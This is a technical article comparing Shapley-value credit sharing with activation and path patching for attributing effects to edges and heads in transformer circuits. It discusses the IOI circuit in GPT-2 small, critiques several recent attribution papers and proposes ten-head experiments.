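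Measuring the paths in sequence makes the effects add up. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) pairs a "pure" effect along one set of paths with a "total" effect along the rest, and the two sum to the whole change. But the paths measured second get the entire interaction. In the product, they get 1 and the others get 0, and reversing the order swaps these values. Singal and Michailidis consider this fix ad hoc, since a graph with three routes has six possible sequences. For the product, their method averages over the two sequences.

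### When the numbers agree

With two paths, simple algebra shows when the three measurements differ. Let $\Delta$ be the total change in output, $\text{on}_p$ the effect of switching on path $p$ alone, and $\text{off}_p$ the loss from switching it off alone. The interaction is what the separate effects leave unexplained, $I=\Delta-\text{on}_1-\text{on}_2$. Then the loss and the Shapley share $\phi_p$ are

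$$\text{off}_p=\text{on}_p+I,\qquad \phi_p=\text{on}_p+\tfrac12 I$$

The "on" effects sum to $\Delta-I$, the "off" effects to $\Delta+I$, and the shares to $\Delta$. All three agree if $I$ is 0 and differ otherwise. In the following table, two messages, $P$ and $Q$, each go from 0 to 1 and have the same results.

| Output | Total change | On alone | Off alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P+Q$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
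| $P\times Q$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 if $P$ or $Q$ is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 if exactly one of them is 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

There is no interaction in the additive case. Edges in a linear graph don't interact either, because each edge's effect is the product $\Delta_j\,a_{jk}\,T_k$ regardless of the values the other edges carry. The gradient of a linear graph is constant, so edge attribution patching is also exact there.

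The OR case shows saturation, where either message is enough and the other adds nothing. Its shares are the same as those of the product, even though the product requires both messages. The two patching effects distinguish these cases.

In the last row, each message raises the output when it arrives first and lowers it when it arrives second. These effects cancel in the average, so both shares are 0, even though patching either message always changes the output. Any equal split would give each message 0, because the total change is 0.

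When many players act together, a player's share may not lie between the two patching effects. Singal and Michailidis cite a story in which 100 fishermen all overfish a lake, though 10 would have been enough to kill its fish. If only one fisherman overfished, the fish would survive, and if only one stopped, they would still die. Both patching effects are therefore 0, but the Shapley value gives each fisherman a share of 1/100.

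Redundancy may also explain a result from the IOI circuit. Gu and colleagues report that edge attribution patching misses some of the S-Inhibition heads when it keeps few edges. They suggest that each head scores low because the heads work cooperatively. But if the heads' effects multiplied together, the gradient at the clean run would be high. Low scores are more likely if the four heads can stand in for one another, or if the attention they influence is saturated. They don't test these explanations.

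### What the averaged gradient recovers

Averaging the gradient brings the estimate closer to a share. In the product, the gradient for each path rises linearly from 0 at the background to 1 at the foreground, so its average is 1/2. With only five steps, the formula above gives 0.6.

For $Y=a(b+c-bc)$, the average gradients are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are the ordinary Shapley values. This works for any output that is linear in each player separately. At the fraction $t$, the gradient for a player averages its marginal contributions as if every other player had joined with probability $t$. Averaging over $t$ then gives a coalition of $s$ other players the weight

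$$\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

which is its weight in Shapley's formula.

A transformer is not linear in each component's output, so the match can fail. Let $X_2=X_1^2$ and $Y=X_2^2$, with $X_1$ going from 0 to 1. There is only one path, so both of its edges should get the whole change of 1. The averaged gradient gives 1 to $X_1\to X_2$ but only 2/3 to $X_2\to Y$. The formula moves $X_1$ in even steps and weights them equally, which gives too little weight to the later steps, where $X_2$ changes faster and the gradient is larger. Integrated gradients can reduce errors from saturation, but this edge score doesn't guarantee that credits add up.

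### Flow conservation and cancellation

Exact patching effects don't conserve flow either. In the network where b and c feed a node M, M is 1 if b or c is 1, and $Y$ is 1 only if both a and M are 1. Switching off the edge from b or c to M alone has no effect, because the other input still activates M. Switching off the edge from M to $Y$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. The effects of M's incoming edges therefore sum to 0, while the effect of its outgoing edge is 1. Shapley Flow assigns 1/6 to each incoming edge and 1/3 to the outgoing one.

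The imbalance can also go the other way. If X reaches b and c through the relay G, switching off the edge from X to G sets both b and c to 0 and lowers the output by 1. Switching off only one of the edges leaving G doesn't change the output, because the other still activates M. No single scaling factor could turn patching effects into a conserved flow, because their total grows at one node and shrinks at another.

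A conserved flow can still mislead because it gives net amounts. Suppose M goes from 0 to 1, N copies M, and $Y=5M-4N$. The edge M→Y carries 5, the path through N carries −4, and the edge into M carries only their sum, 1. Pearl describes a similar case in which a birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis, so its total effect could be small even if its direct effect were large.

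Patching gives the same numbers here because the equations are linear. The problem arises when an analyst selects edges by the size of their scores. Keeping every edge with an absolute score of at least 2 would keep all the edges after M but drop the one that feeds it. M would then stay at its background value, and the selected edges would transmit no effect. In the IOI circuit, a component that feeds both Name Movers and Negative Name Movers could be missed this way. Summing the absolute credits on a node's outgoing edges, which gives 9 for M, would reveal activity that the net credit of 1 hides.

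### Dividing a change or predicting an edit

Conserved credits can describe how the whole change passes through the network. If the edges across a cut have credits of 3, 2 and 1, they account for a half, a third and a sixth of the change. Patching effects can't give such shares, because they may sum to much more or less than the total, as in the fishermen example, where they sum to 0.

Shared credit can also reveal an influence that both single patches miss. In Singal and Michailidis's election example, all three voters start undecided. Two then vote for candidate 1 and one for candidate 2, so candidate 1 wins. The dissenter's vote alone wouldn't make candidate 1 win, and removing it from the final count wouldn't change the result, so both of its patching effects are 0. The Shapley credits are 2/3 for each supporter and −1/3 for the dissenter, because the dissenter's vote can block a win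 when only one supporter has voted. Similarly, when the measure is whether a model's answer is right, a component that lowers support for that answer but is outweighed could have two patching effects of 0 and a nonzero Shapley credit.

Patching is useful because it predicts what a particular edit will do. Pearl imagines that the drug's maker wants to remove the headache and asks whether the drug would still work. For the patient in the example, the natural direct effect correctly predicts that it wouldn't, while a share of 1/2 for the direct path might suggest that half the benefit would remain. Similarly, Pearl notes that if a law prevents employers from learning an applicant's gender, the indirect effect, through qualifications, predicts the difference in hiring that would remain.

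Wang, Wiens and Lundberg claim that users can tell from edge credits what would happen if a single causal link broke. This is true in their linear tests but not in general. In the product, breaking a link with a credit of 1/2 lowers the output by 1, and in their OR example it doesn't change the output.

Patching effects also depend less on how the analyst draws the graph. Adding the relay G between X and the pair b and c changed a's credit from 2/3 to 1/2, but in both versions switching off a's message lowers the output by 1, and switching off b's or c's leaves it unchanged. Replacing the same message has the same effect however the network above it is drawn. The effect still depends on which run the experimenter starts from, as the product example shows.

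Singal and Michailidis aim to apportion responsibility after the fact. They accept that this differs from deciding beforehand what to change, for which the effects of joint interventions matter. For an engineer about to remove an edge from a model, testing that removal directly gives better evidence than any share. A share is more useful for describing where a change came from, provided the reader also knows whether the paths depend on each other or duplicate each other.

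### Three meanings of agreement

A claim that a credit method "agrees" with a circuit could mean three things:

- The same ranking: both methods put the edges in the same order of importance. A rank correlation measures how nearly this holds.
- The same selected edges: the two circuits contain the same connections. One common measure divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either circuit.
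- Equal faithfulness: the two subgraphs reproduce the full model's behaviour equally well when everything outside them is patched.

If two rankings are identical and have no ties, keeping the same number of edges from each gives the same circuit, which has the same faithfulness under the same test. Neither result is guaranteed when the agreement is only partial or the selection rules differ.

Two methods can have a high rank correlation and still completely disagree about which edges belong in the circuit. Suppose they rank the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small identically, except that the top 325 in one list swap places with the next 325. The rank correlation is still above 0.9999, but the top 1% of the two lists have no edges in common.

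Patching effects and shares can rank messages identically but lead to different circuits if the analyst uses a cutoff score. For a, b and c, the effects of switching off each message are 1, 0 and 0, and the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Both rank a first and tie b and c. If the analyst keeps every message with a score above 0, using the patching effects leaves only a and an output of 0, while using the shares keeps all three messages and the full output of 1.

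Two circuits can share most of their edges and still differ greatly in faithfulness. In the product, the circuit with all three edges outputs 1, but removing any one edge makes the output 0. The full and reduced circuits share two of three edges, but the full one reproduces the whole change and the reduced one reproduces none of it.

Two circuits can also be equally faithful without containing the same edges. In the example with a, b and c, the pair a and b gives the full output, and so does the pair a and c. A method that finds one pair hasn't failed just because a published circuit contains the other. Dividing credit among edges is a different problem from finding the best small set of them. The shares in each of those pairs sum to only 5/6, and the shares of b and c sum to 1/3 even though that pair produces nothing.

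Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found this kind of discrepancy in trained models. They compared circuits in five language models for ten tasks, half testing formal skills such as grammar and half testing functional skills such as reasoning. Circuits for different formal tasks overlapped little, which counts against a single shared grammar mechanism. But formal circuits performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Although the study compared tasks rather than credit methods, it shows that overlap and faithfulness can support different conclusions about the same circuits.

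A circuit's faithfulness depends on how it is measured. Haklay and colleagues use a "soft" measure, which divides the circuit's score by the full model's, and a "hard" one, which checks whether both output the same final token. A circuit can retain most of the score and still output a different token, or output the same token with a much smaller margin.

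## Experiments inside neural networks

The examples so far are functions small enough to solve by hand. For a trained network, the test is whether shared credit picks out a circuit already found by patching, such as the IOI circuit. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run Shapley Flow, recursive Shapley values, asymmetric values or Owen values on a transformer's internal graph and compared the result with a known circuit. The closest evidence comes from methods that use Shapley values for one step or that measure the same coalitions for another purpose.

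### Attention flows

An early attempt to connect Shapley values with a transformer's graph used attention weights. In 2020 Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention flow, which treats the model as a network of pipes. Each token position in each layer is a node, and the attention weight between two positions is the capacity of the pipe between them. A standard algorithm then finds the largest flow the pipes can carry from input to output.

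Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, treat the nodes of one layer as the players and define a coalition's value as the flow through its members. They argue that each node's outflow is its Shapley value. Their proof computes the flow once on the whole graph and then blocks nodes. Blocking a node removes its own outflow and leaves the others' unchanged, so a node adds its own outflow to any coalition it joins. The result doesn't extend to players in several layers, because the same flow passes through successive layers and the outflows add up to more than the total flow.

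A year later, Metzger, Siber and colleagues disputed the proof even for a single layer in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), because nodes in the same layer can share limited capacity further on. In their example, two tokens each have a pipe of capacity 0.5 to a third node, whose only onward pipe also has capacity 0.5. Either token alone can send 0.5, and the two together can send no more than that. The algorithm may send all of the flow through one token and none through the other. This violates Shapley's symmetry axiom, because the two tokens are interchangeable. Recomputing the flow for every coalition would give each token 0.25.

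Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a coalition's value as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value by definition, a correspondence they call trivial. In their example, the two values are 0.5 each, and their sum is twice what the pipes can carry. Any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for the game that adds them up, so calling the flows Shapley values means little unless one knows the value function. In both papers, that function measures attention rather than the model's output, so it can't predict what patching a head would do.

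### Message flows in graph networks

Another early line of work treated whole paths as the players, but in graph neural networks rather than transformers. These networks process data such as molecules or road maps, and in each layer every node updates its value using messages from its neighbours. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) calls a route through all the layers a message flow, which corresponds to a path in a computation graph.

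They motivate the choice with the example of a traffic jam. Suppose two roads lead into a crossroads from different places, two others lead out to different places, and all four matter. A planner who has only a score for each road can't tell which way the cars from one place leave, and so can't tell where to build an overpass. Edge credits in a transformer have the same limitation. They measure how much credit enters and leaves a head, but different ways of dividing credit among complete paths can produce the same edge totals.

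Nobody can remove one message flow by itself, because removing a connection in one layer removes every flow that uses it. Gui and colleagues therefore remove these layer connections, estimate each flow's marginal contributions from the results, and use the estimates as initial scores. They then train the scores to identify flows that are necessary or sufficient for the prediction. The trained scores are no longer Shapley values, and their sum need not equal the change in output. In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that such methods are generally not designed to satisfy completeness, their term for efficiency.

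Path patching and Shapley Flow avoid the removal problem, but at a high cost when there are many paths.

### Shapley shares for queries, keys and values

In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) present the closest published method to Shapley credit on a transformer's edges. They hypothesize that an answer token, given to the model on its own, activates the components that would produce it as an answer. For a prompt about the capital of France, they run "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and subtract one final vector from the other to get a direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

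The experiments then compare a clean prompt with an altered one. A component's direct score $S_c$ is the change in its output along the answer direction. Because the residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, these scores add up to its total change along that direction.

A head may also matter because it affects later heads. To score the edge from component $i$ to head $j$, Saurez and colleagues calculate what fraction of the relevant change in $j$'s queries came from $i$, and do the same for its keys and values. These fractions, $R^{Q}_{ij}$, $R^{K}_{ij}$ and $R^{V}_{ij}$, each sum to 1 over all earlier components. They then use the Shapley value to weight the query, key and value channels.

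The players are the head's queries, keys and values. For each of the eight coalitions, the method reruns the head with clean activations for the channels in the coalition and altered ones for the rest, and measures the output along the answer direction. In a made-up Name Mover head, suppose the altered query puts 0.2 of the attention on "Mary" and the clean query puts 0.8 there. The value copied from that position contributes 0 in the altered run and 1 in the clean run, and the keys don't change. The output is 0 with only the clean query, 0.2 with only the clean value, and 0.8 with both. The query adds 0 if it joins before the value and 0.6 if it joins after, so its credit is the average, 0.3. The value adds 0.2 if it joins before the query and 0.8 if it joins after, so its credit is 0.5. The keys' credit is 0.

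The edge score combines the shares $\phi$ with the fractions:

$$E_{i\to j}=S_j\left(\phi_Q R^{Q}_{ij}+\phi_K R^{K}_{ij}+\phi_V R^{V}_{ij}\right)$$

A backward pass starts at the last layer and adds each edge's score to the component the edge comes from. It replaces $S_j$ with a total score $T_j$, which includes the head's influence on later components. If the three shares are rescaled to sum to 1, the scores of the edges into each head add up to $T_j$, so the method conserves flow. However, the printed pseudocode multiplies by $T_j$ twice, once inside the edge score and once when it adds that score to the earlier component. This would break conservation and is probably a misprint, since nothing in the paper's derivation requires the second factor.

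The method takes little compute because it treats each head as a separate small game. GPT-2 small's 144 heads need only 1,152 head evaluations, compared with about $10^{46}$ coalitions for exact Owen values with the same three channels grouped by head. However, Owen values would average over which other heads are on, so they could reflect that one Name Mover can replace another. The scores in *Circuit Fingerprints* can't, because they come from two ordinary runs in which every head is present.

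### How well the scores find circuits

Saurez and colleagues compared their method with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) on IOI, subject-verb agreement and multiple-choice questions. They used four models with 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They left out multiple-choice questions for GPT-2 small, which has no circuit for that task.

Their two metrics come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps the highest-scoring fraction $k$ of the edges, where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

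$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\left|1-f(k)\right|dk$$

A high CPR means that the circuits preserve performance at many sizes. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that make the correct answer less likely. CMD counts any difference from the full model's performance as an error, so 0 is the best score. The table gives the CMD values.

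| Model | Task | EAP | EAP-IG | *Circuit Fingerprints* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | IOI | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Agreement | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | IOI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Agreement | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
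| Llama 3.2-1B | Multiple choice | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| OPT-1.3B | IOI | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| OPT-1.3B | Agreement | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| OPT-1.3B | Multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

*Circuit Fingerprints* beats EAP once, ties with it three times and does worse seven times. EAP-IG beats *Circuit Fingerprints* in all eleven comparisons, though often by a small margin. Saurez and colleagues say they aim to show that the answer direction contains circuit information, not to provide the best method. They attribute part of the gap to their simplifications, which ignore normalisation and indirect effects from earlier token positions.

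The published CPR values contain errors. Four of the multiple-choice entries lie between 92.0 and 95.0, while the rest of the column lies between 0.87 and 0.96, so these four are evidently percentages. For IOI on OPT-1.3B, EAP-IG has a reported CMD of 0.00 and CPR of 1.50, but by definition CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 1.50 requires a CMD of at least 0.50. The intended CPR was probably 1.00.

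Even the correct values depend little on how small circuits perform, because the integral weights all circuit sizes equally and circuits with at most 5% of the edges make up only 5% of the range. A method whose circuits failed completely below that size and matched the model perfectly above it would have a CMD of 0.05, similar to many of the values in the table. In GPT-2 small, 5% of the 32,491 edges is still about 1,600 edges.

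These metrics also measure only faithfulness. For the other two meanings of agreement, a similar ranking and the same selected edges, Saurez and colleagues provide a figure showing their head scores beside EAP-IG's on an IOI prompt. Both methods highlight heads in layers 9 to 11.

None of the experiments isolates the Shapley step. A test of it would replace the Shapley shares with fixed thirds, keep the rest of the method unchanged, and check whether the circuits get worse. Without that comparison, the answer direction could be responsible for all of the method's success. In a further experiment on 100 IOI prompts, pushing the model's activations along the answer directions lowered the probability of the right name to 0.014, and ordinary patching lowered it to 0. This supports the directions but doesn't test the division among channels.

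The shares agree only partly with the published circuit. Saurez and colleagues find that queries dominate in the Name Movers and keys dominate in the S-Inhibition heads. The first result fits the circuit, because S-Inhibition heads influence the Name Movers through their queries. The second doesn't, because Wang and colleagues found that the duplication signal enters the S-Inhibition heads through their values. The value function may explain the mismatch, since it measures how far an S-Inhibition head itself pushes the output towards the answer, while the head's main effect is to change where later heads attend. The restriction to the final token position may also matter, because the duplication signal starts at the second "John".

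### A comparison without Shapley values

Other ways of passing credit backwards can recover the same connections. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, a method that needs only one run of the model, with no patching, gradients or altered prompt. UNPACK holds the attention patterns and MLP activations at their values from that run. It then divides the answer's score among the components that contributed to it directly, divides each component's credit among those that fed into it, and continues back to the input. At each attention head, a third of the credit goes through each of the queries, keys and values, regardless of what the head does.

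Chen and colleagues tested the routes on 100 IOI prompts with GPT-2 small. Starting from the heads with one role, they ranked the earlier heads that fed into them through a given channel. The table shows the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching, along with one comparison through the wrong channel.

| Receiving heads | Channel | Sending heads | Median rank | How often found |
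|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | Queries | S-Inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| S-Inhibition | Values | Duplicate Token | 1 | 95% |
| S-Inhibition | Values | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Keys | Previous Token | 3 | 98% |
| Name Movers | Keys (comparison) | S-Inhibition | 10 | 48% |

UNPACK therefore recovers the S-Inhibition heads' value connection, whereas the Shapley shares in *Circuit Fingerprints* give more credit to keys. The two results aren't directly comparable, because UNPACK ranks the heads within each channel and doesn't measure which channel matters most. Replacing the fixed thirds with Shapley shares would multiply all the scores in a channel by the same number, leaving the rankings essentially unchanged. The change would matter only for comparing routes through different channels.

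The rankings leave out layer 0, which contains two of the three Duplicate Token heads. Chen and colleagues found that including that layer made some ranks worse, because its components received high credit on every prompt. They therefore repeated the analysis on control prompts in which no name occurs twice. In layers 2 to 6, the components of the published connections appeared among the feeders 30 to 70 percentage points less often than on the original prompts. Unclaimed components appeared at most 19 points less often, and the frequency of layer-0 components hardly changed. Chen and colleagues compare the layer-0 components to a bias term, which contributes to the output whether or not the model is doing the task.

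Methods that credit the difference between a background and a foreground run are better suited here, because contributions that are the same in both runs cancel out. UNPACK needed a control prompt to detect these contributions, although it was meant to work without one.

### All coalitions of ten heads

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful data for testing Shapley credit, though it doesn't report Shapley values. It measures GPT-2 small's logit difference for all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ coalitions of ten heads from the IOI circuit: three Name Movers, four S-Inhibition heads, and one each from the Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token classes. The whole experiment used 30 prompts for each of five random seeds and took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

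If a head is outside the coalition, they replace its output with its average output over 30 sentences that contain three unrelated names. They describe the heads in the coalition as "unchanged", which most likely means that these heads compute normally from the input they receive, since the replacement affects only the removed heads' outputs. The results fit this reading, because the Induction head and the S-Inhibition heads achieve more together than separately, as one would expect if the later heads read the earlier head's signal. The heads outside the ten presumably run as usual.

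Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single score doesn't show how players work together. In their main example, the output is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. Knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, so the benefit comes only when all three are known. Ordinary Shapley values would give each input a third of the benefit, just as they would if the three inputs contributed separately and equally.

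They therefore report the range of a head's marginal contributions. The head's unique part $U$ is its smallest contribution to any coalition, and $\pi$ is its contribution when it joins first. The redundant part is $\pi-U$, and the synergistic part is the largest contribution minus $\pi$. The table gives the original range instead of the derived parts. Its last column comes from an extension of the study to 26 heads.

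| Head | Role | Smallest | Joining first | Largest | Joining first, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 | 0.36 |
| 7.3 | S-Inhibition | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.02 |
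| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 | −0.62 |

Ordinary, asymmetric and Owen values are all weighted averages of a head's marginal contributions, so each must lie between the smallest and largest contribution. In this game, every such method therefore gives positive credit to the S-Inhibition, Induction and Duplicate Token heads. The sign of a Name Mover's credit may depend on which joining orders the method allows.

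A Name Mover can score below zero because, without the S-Inhibition heads, it may copy "John". Aghilar and colleagues explain head 9.6's large negative value by saying it acts as a backup head, although Wang and colleagues list it as one of the three main Name Movers. The real backup heads are not among the ten players, so they may hide part of what 9.6 does.

Wang and colleagues found heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 by path patching in the intact model. Aghilar and colleagues say that patching one head at a time nearly misses these heads. That is true of their version, which restores one head while the other nine stay removed, but not of patching in general.

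The results for pairs match the circuit more clearly. The synergy of a pair of heads is the largest amount, over all coalitions, by which their joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate contributions. Redundancy is the largest amount by which it falls short of that sum in any coalition. The table shows averages by role.

| Pair | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
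| Induction and Previous Token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate Token and S-Inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate Token and Induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two Name Movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |

In the first three rows, one head passes a signal to the other, so each depends on the other. The Duplicate Token and Induction heads produce the same signal by different routes, so either can partly replace the other. This is good evidence that coalition values contain information about the circuit's structure, but a single share for each head would lose much of that information.

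Some of the paper's statements don't match its numbers. Aghilar and colleagues predicted more redundancy than synergy within the Name Mover and S-Inhibition classes, and they report in the appendix that the prediction held, but their figures in the last two rows show more synergy than redundancy. They also give the strongest pair's synergy minus redundancy as 0.193, although the four pairs in the first row average 0.380.

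The extension to 26 heads needs caution too. Only 23 of the heads are in the published circuit, because 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6 replace 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9. Evaluating all of the roughly 67 million coalitions would take more than two years at the speed of the first experiment, so the researchers must have used a sample. The smallest and largest contributions in a sample may not be the true extremes.

A head's score for joining first depends heavily on which heads are counted as players. Head 8.6 has the highest score when there are ten players, but scores almost zero when there are 26 and the empty coalition has 16 more heads removed. Across the ten heads scored both ways, the rank correlation is only about 0.59. The Negative Name Movers, which normally work against the answer, have the highest scores of all 26 heads, at 1.05 and 1.17.

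### A test with ten heads

Researchers could compare the credit rules directly on the ten-head data without running the model again, because Aghilar and colleagues stored the value of every coalition. The heads lie in seven layers, and the table shows what each rule requires.

| Rule | Joining orders | Coalitions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |
| Asymmetric, earlier layers first | 8 | 14 |
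| Owen, grouped by layer | 40,320 | 512 |
| Owen, grouped by role | 17,280 | 352 |

The A, B and Y example suggests how layer order should affect credit. Under this knock-out test, A alone gives 1, because B stays at its background value. B alone gives 0, because it computes its value from an A that is still 0. Together they give 3. Putting A first gives A and B credits of (1, 2), putting B first gives (3, 0), and the ordinary average is (2, 1). So putting earlier layers first should move credit towards the Name Movers, and putting later layers first should move it towards the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. If the credits for IOI didn't shift this way, heads outside the ten would probably be carrying much of the signal.

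The same values can be used to score the results. For each number of heads from one to nine, an analyst would take the heads with the most credit and look up how well that subset performs. There are only 252 subsets of five heads, for example, so the analyst can easily find the best one and compare each rule's choice with it. To avoid fitting the noise in one set of prompts, the analyst should calculate the credits from four of the random seeds and score them on the fifth.

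All ten heads belong to the published circuit, so this comparison can't show whether a rule rejects irrelevant heads. Adding five heads from outside the circuit would fix this, but it would raise the number of coalitions to 32,768, and evaluating them would take about 11 hours at the original speed.

### A test with edges

Testing Shapley Flow and recursive values requires a graph with few paths. One option is a graph of the same ten heads, the input and the output, with every forward connection between them. The input node would be the residual stream after layer 0, and all other components would keep their values from the altered prompt. This graph has 63 edges and 432 paths, compared with about $10^{17}$ paths in the full graph of heads and MLP blocks.

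The analyst should first check that the ten heads, with the rest of the network fixed in this way, reproduce most of the change in logit difference. If they don't, the graph needs more components, perhaps including some MLP blocks, before it is worth dividing the credit.

Shapley Flow and the recursive method are both practical on ordinary hardware. Shapley Flow with 1,000 sampled edge orders would take 432,000 runs per prompt, or about an hour at the speed of the ten-head experiment. The recursive method would take about 20,000 runs for each sample of active sister edges, just to score the edges into the output.

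The three meanings of agreement then need separate scores:

- For the ranking, compare the credits with exact patching effects. Switching each edge on alone and off alone takes 126 runs per prompt. Report the rank correlation for each direction separately.
- For the selected edges, use the 52 edges that leave a head. Of these, 24 join roles that Wang and colleagues connected, or lead from a Name Mover to the output. Choosing 24 at random would give about 11 of them, so a useful method has to find clearly more.
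- For faithfulness, keep the 10, 20 or 30 edges with the largest scores, patch the rest, and measure the output on new prompts. Circuits of the same size chosen by patching effects, by EAP-IG and at random would serve as comparisons.

The overlap score favours patching because Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the published connections. Running both flow methods on the same prompts would also show how often they disagree in a trained network and whether the disagreements affect which edges are included in the circuit.
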